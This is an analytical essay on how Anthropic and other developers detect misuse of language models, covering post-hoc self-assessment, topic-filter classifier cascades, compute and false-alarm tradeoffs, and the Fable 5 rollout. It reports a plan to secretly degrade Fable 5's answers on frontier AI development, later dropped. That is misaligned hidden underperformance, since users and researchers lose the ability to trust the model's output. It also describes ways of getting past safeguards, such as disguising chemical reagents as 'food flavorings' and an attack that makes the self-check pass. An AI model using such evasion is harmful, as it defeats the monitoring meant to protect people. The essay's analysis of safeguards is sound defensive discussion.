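In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic described a method that checks a conversation only after Claude has answered. The software adds a short hidden instruction after each response, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact assessment of whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

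Each check takes little compute because the conversation is already in Claude's key-value cache, so the model reads only the instruction and writes a few tokens. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that, according to Anthropic, the checks add 10 tokens each and take less than 2% of total compute. Ten tokens are too few for a full assessment with an explanation, so the figure presumably describes the usual case, in which Claude finds nothing wrong.

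Self-assessment adds a smaller percentage of compute as answers get longer. Generating ten extra tokens adds 10% to the work of writing a 100-token answer, 2% for a 500-token answer and 0.5% for a 2,000-token answer. By contrast, the compute used by a classifier that reads every token grows with the length of the answer. Self-assessment therefore suits long answers better than short ones.

The system's compute overhead would be just under 2%, about twice the January classifiers' 1%, but it covers a much wider range of harm. Prothom Alo reports that in August 2026 alone, the system identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to a single customer. The weapons classifiers do not look for such material. In another test, Anthropic's researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats.

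Prothom Alo also reports that OpenAI's safeguards can take up to 16% of its computing capacity. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2% because it is a maximum and covers all of OpenAI's safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 against a stronger classifier, a model prompted to judge conversations. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both models miss.

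A false positive rate of 1% is acceptable for a list that people review in order of priority, but far too high for blocking. It would flag 10,000 harmless conversations per million, 20 times the number of requests that the January system refused for any reason. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic uses self-assessment only as a monitor and relies on its existing real-time safeguards to block harmful requests. By the time Claude has written its assessment, a user who asked for something dangerous may already have read the answer. Anthropic can still use the assessment to close an account or improve its other classifiers.

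With self-assessment, an attack that gets Claude to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless, because the same model makes both judgements from the same text. A separate guard may avoid this weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss misuse when someone deliberately tries to evade it.

Running self-assessment during the answer would remove most of its compute savings. With a 10-token assessment after every 20 tokens, a 500-token answer would require 25 assessments, or 250 extra tokens. The model would write 50% more text and would also have to read the assessment instruction each time.

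## Why developers reserve the strongest classifiers for a few dangerous subjects

Checking for help with weapons now adds only about 1% to Anthropic's compute, but the company still blocks answers in real time on just a few subjects. Compute was a larger obstacle for its first classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues write that the 2025 system's compute overhead and refusal rate both made it less practical to deploy. When Anthropic explained its choice of subjects in 2026, it cited the severity of the harm and treated mistakenly blocking harmless requests as the main drawback.

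### Which subjects, and for what reasons

Anthropic has put blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models. In June 2026 it added more classifiers to Claude Fable 5. Vetted organisations can use the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and the development of frontier AI models.

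For cybersecurity and biology, the stated reason is uplift, meaning help with causing serious harm that a person could not get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Anthropic adds that criminals can make money from cyberattacks, so they will work hard to get around the safeguards. The launch announcement discusses the harmless requests that the classifiers will block but does not mention the compute they use.

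Anthropic's own tests give some support to treating these subjects differently. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of 250 trials. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model available to the public before Fable 5, did so in 8.8%. In a trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift, but ten people are too few to measure how much. Testers also found arithmetic errors and plans that only trained chemists could have scaled up.

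Anthropic's formal risk thresholds don't determine which subjects get a classifier. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two categories of cyber risk but still blocked offensive uses. It also judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold for biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and restricted most biology anyway.

The other two subjects have a weaker connection to severe harm. Anthropic restricts distillation because the copied abilities could end up in models without safeguards. It restricts frontier AI development because it worries about speeding up competitors who may be less careful, though it says it is unsure how severe that risk is. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in both restrictions, so severity alone may not explain them.

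Other developers have started with similar subjects. Google DeepMind developed its Gemini probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's system screens for high-risk topics such as biology.

### OpenAI's two tiers

In the OpenAI cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first tier identifies a conversation's topic, and a monitor in the second tier classifies the conversation as dangerous or safe. Compute still limits how strong the monitor can be. A monitor as large as the model it guards would double the compute if it read all traffic, but would add only 3% if it read only biology conversations and those made up 3% of traffic. An operator who restricts the monitor to one topic can therefore use a much stronger model than anyone would run on all traffic.

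A topic filter works best for subjects with their own vocabulary, such as virology. It works less well for fraud, because a phishing email is meant to read like an ordinary email from a bank. A first-stage filter for fraud would have to recognise signs of deception instead. Attackers can also hide the topic. In Anthropic's tests, some of them got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and a filter that relied on the literal meaning of those words would not send the conversation to the monitor.

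### The argument for restriction

The main reason to reserve real-time blocking for the most severe harms is that finding them later is much less useful than finding fraud later. Scammers who use a model to write emails repeat the fraud many times, so a monitor that finds it a day later still helps. The developer can close the account and warn the victims, and a bank can sometimes recover the money. A weapon has to work only once, and a pathogen cannot be recalled after its release.

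The safeguards have drawbacks for every user. Besides using compute and wrongly stopping some responses, Fable 5's safeguards reduced privacy. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It later let eligible customers use the model without this storage.

Classifiers are also more useful in technically difficult subjects, because attackers often have to disguise their requests to get past them, and the disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks while testing Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This is a serious problem for someone who needs correct laboratory instructions, but less so for a scammer, because the weakened model can still write a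 convincing email.

Building a classifier for each subject also takes a lot of human work. For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of misuse, automatically generated attacks on the classifiers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts by itself. It then ran a bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing and brought in outside teams. It also has to check the credentials of security professionals who want an exemption. Developers would have to repeat most of this work for fraud, self-harm and every other subject, even if the finished classifier used little compute.

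For some subjects, blocking may be the wrong response. A person who writes about suicidal thoughts needs a good answer, and a classifier that cuts the answer off halfway may make things worse. Training the model to answer well meets that need directly. A classifier could help only if the software replaced the answer with something better, such as a crisis line and a more careful reply.

### The argument for checking everything

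Fraud, harassment and bad advice about self-harm also matter, and they are far more common than attempts to build weapons. A small general guard model can screen for all of them. A guard with 0.6 billion parameters adds about 2% to the compute of a 27-billion-parameter model.

The alternatives to a classifier also have gaps. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it could improve in some areas of child safety. The company dealt with these problems largely by changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) in its own chat product, claude.ai. Other companies that build products on Claude write their own system prompts, so the change does not protect their users, whereas a classifier running on all traffic would. Anthropic's self-assessment covers many more kinds of harm than its blocking classifiers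 do, but it runs only after the user has the answer.

Cost is a weak objection to a classifier whose overhead is near 1%. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, passing that overhead on to customers would add 50 cents. Anthropic later cut typical bills by about 25% by charging less for text the model had already processed, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. A company that can change its prices that much could probably absorb a few more percent for safety.

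The overhead is near 1% partly because the weapons policy is narrow. Anthropic's probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a policy that also covered fraud, self-harm and harassment would send more. Ten separate cascades like the one for weapons would add about 10%. A single classifier for all ten subjects should add less. At worst, if it ran on every exchange, it would add roughly 15–18%, based on the earlier estimates for Anthropic's second stage. Most operators would notice that much overhead, but it is below the 23.7% of Anthropic's first system.

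Compute is still a reason not to run the largest classifiers on everything, but it no longer explains why a developer would leave common harms without any real-time check. The risk of wrongly stopping safe answers is a better explanation. The smallest Qwen guard in the Russian test wrongly flagged about 9,000 safe answers per million, while Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged about 500 requests per million, counting both safe and harmful ones. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but a general guard that blocked answers at anything like the Qwen guard's rate would annoy far more users than the weapons classifiers do.

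### A worked example

The following example compares a strong classifier for one dangerous subject with one for a broad list of harms. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the tradeoff works and don't come from any developer.

- Of a million exchanges, 2% concern the dangerous subject, and 20% concern some subject on the broad list, which includes the dangerous one.
- Ten exchanges would produce seriously harmful answers on the dangerous subject. On the whole broad list, 1,000 would produce harmful answers of some kind.
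- The classifier adds 15% to the compute for every exchange it reads.
- It stops 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones on the subjects it covers, and nothing else.
- A topic filter passes on exactly the right exchanges and uses almost no compute.

| | One dangerous subject | Broad list |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the classifier reads | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Compute overhead with the topic filter | 0.3% | 3% |
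| Compute overhead without it | 15% | 15% |
| Harmful exchanges stopped | 9 | 900 |
| Harmless exchanges stopped | 200 | 1,990 |
| Harmless exchanges stopped per harmful one | 22 | 2.2 |

Moving to the broad list adds 2.7 percentage points of compute and stops about 1,800 more harmless exchanges and 891 more harmful ones, or about two harmless exchanges for each harmful one. The classifier for the dangerous subject stops 22 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. By this measure, the broad list is the better tradeoff unless an answer about weapons is at least 11 times as bad as the average harmful answer on the other subjects. Most people would say it is much worse than that, which justifies accepting more false alarms about weapons but doesn't justify letting a fraud through to avoid stopping two harmless exchanges.

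The result depends most on the figure of 1,000 harmful exchanges, which should count only answers that the model's own training fails to prevent. Suppose that training works well on ordinary harms, so that only 50 harmful answers get through on the other subjects instead of 990. The broad list then stops 45 more harmful exchanges but still stops about 1,800 more harmless ones, or 40 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Many operators would refuse that trade for insults or minor scams. Developers should therefore measure how often the model gives harmful answers without a classifier before deciding which subjects the classifier should cover.

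The compute figures change less. Real topic filters make mistakes, and if one also sent 5% of unrelated traffic to the classifier, the overhead would rise from 0.3% to about 1% for the single subject and from 3% to 3.6% for the broad list. The difference would still be less than three percentage points. A better filter can reduce the compute further, but it can't prevent false alarms on subjects the policy covers, because those exchanges are supposed to reach the classifier.

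### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. When it widened its coverage with Fable 5, it redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, including many that it knew were harmless.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It was concerned about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models, without special training, at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier can't easily separate the two uses, because the medical question and the dangerous one may be almost identical.

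Anthropic also accepted classifiers that were too broad because it wanted to release the model soon, and it intended to narrow them later.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses the same design as in its January cascade, a probe followed by a larger classifier. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Developers using the API get an error with a reason by default, but they can have another model answer instead.

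With this fallback, a false alarm disrupts the user much less than a refusal would, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. An attacker whose request is caught also gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would have given anyway. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers respond so consistently.

A fallback can still make the user wait. If the classifier flags the prompt, Opus 4.8 can start almost at once. If the classifier flags the answer after 200 tokens at 50 milliseconds each, the user waits 10 seconds before Opus 4.8 starts, and the first model's work is wasted. Long tasks can waste much more work. On a benchmark in which models write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns.

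Anthropic reported that the safeguards switched models in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% refusal rate of the January weapons classifiers, which is a share of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If the average session had 20 requests and each affected session had only one fallback, less than 0.25% of requests would be affected, which is less than five times the January rate. The share would be higher if people who work on a restricted subject triggered the classifier with every request. The 5% is also not a false positive rate, because the classifiers were meant to redirect harmless biology questions.

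### Complaints and changes

Researchers complained within hours of the release. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that ordinary cancer terminology triggered the safeguards. The article contrasts such reports with Anthropic's 5% figure for fallbacks, but the two are compatible. If fallbacks mostly affect people who work in biology, an immunologist could see one in nearly every session while the average over all users stays below 5%.

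The angriest complaints concerned frontier AI development. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers worse on that subject without telling the user. Understanding AI reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics argued that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Lambert was much milder about the visible filters, which he described in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* as sensitive and frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views.

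Anthropic gave up the hidden version the day after the release. Requests for help with frontier AI development now go openly to an Opus model, like the others. The company kept the restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and repeated that it would make them more precise.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access to it. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards by asking it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

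The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto quotes Anthropic's explanation that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier, and that the company had made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Alberto objects that most people use such a model for coding. Anthropic extended its blocking to something it considered low-risk because the government disagreed, so a developer's choice of subjects can also depend on what regulators will accept.

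Anthropic then narrowed the safeguards several times.

| Date or version | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 released | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1, 2026 | New cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| August 7, 2026 | Narrower biology safeguards | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1 | Finding vulnerabilities allowed | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session |
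| Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | Further narrowing | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Some of these reductions come from a policy change. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do, and this accounts for part of the 60%. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs still go to Opus. In biology, the August update mostly helped people with medical and educational questions, while research and development requests still went to Opus, so the scientists who complained in June may have noticed little difference.

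With Fable 5.2, cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If those two subjects account for all the blocks, an overall reduction of 55% means that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. That fits a product whose users mostly write code. The burden of a restriction depends heavily on who uses the model, since the same cyber classifier would bother very few people in a language-learning app.

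Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as those on 5.1. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection, and users encountered them because the classifiers were imprecise. However, the company measured robustness in early testing, before attackers had had months to look for weaknesses.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. Without strict classifiers on these subjects, Anthropic would keep the model from the public. This makes a fairly high rate of false alarms easier to defend than it would be for fraud or harassment, which have never kept Anthropic from releasing a model.

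Anthropic has since found that its classifiers were not good enough for its next models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. In the same essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

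The pause delayed some launches, which probably cost Anthropic far more than running the classifiers does. A four-day delay takes away about 1% of a model's first year on sale. A larger classifier for the most dangerous subjects would be worth running at several times the present compute if it let the company release a model even a few weeks earlier.
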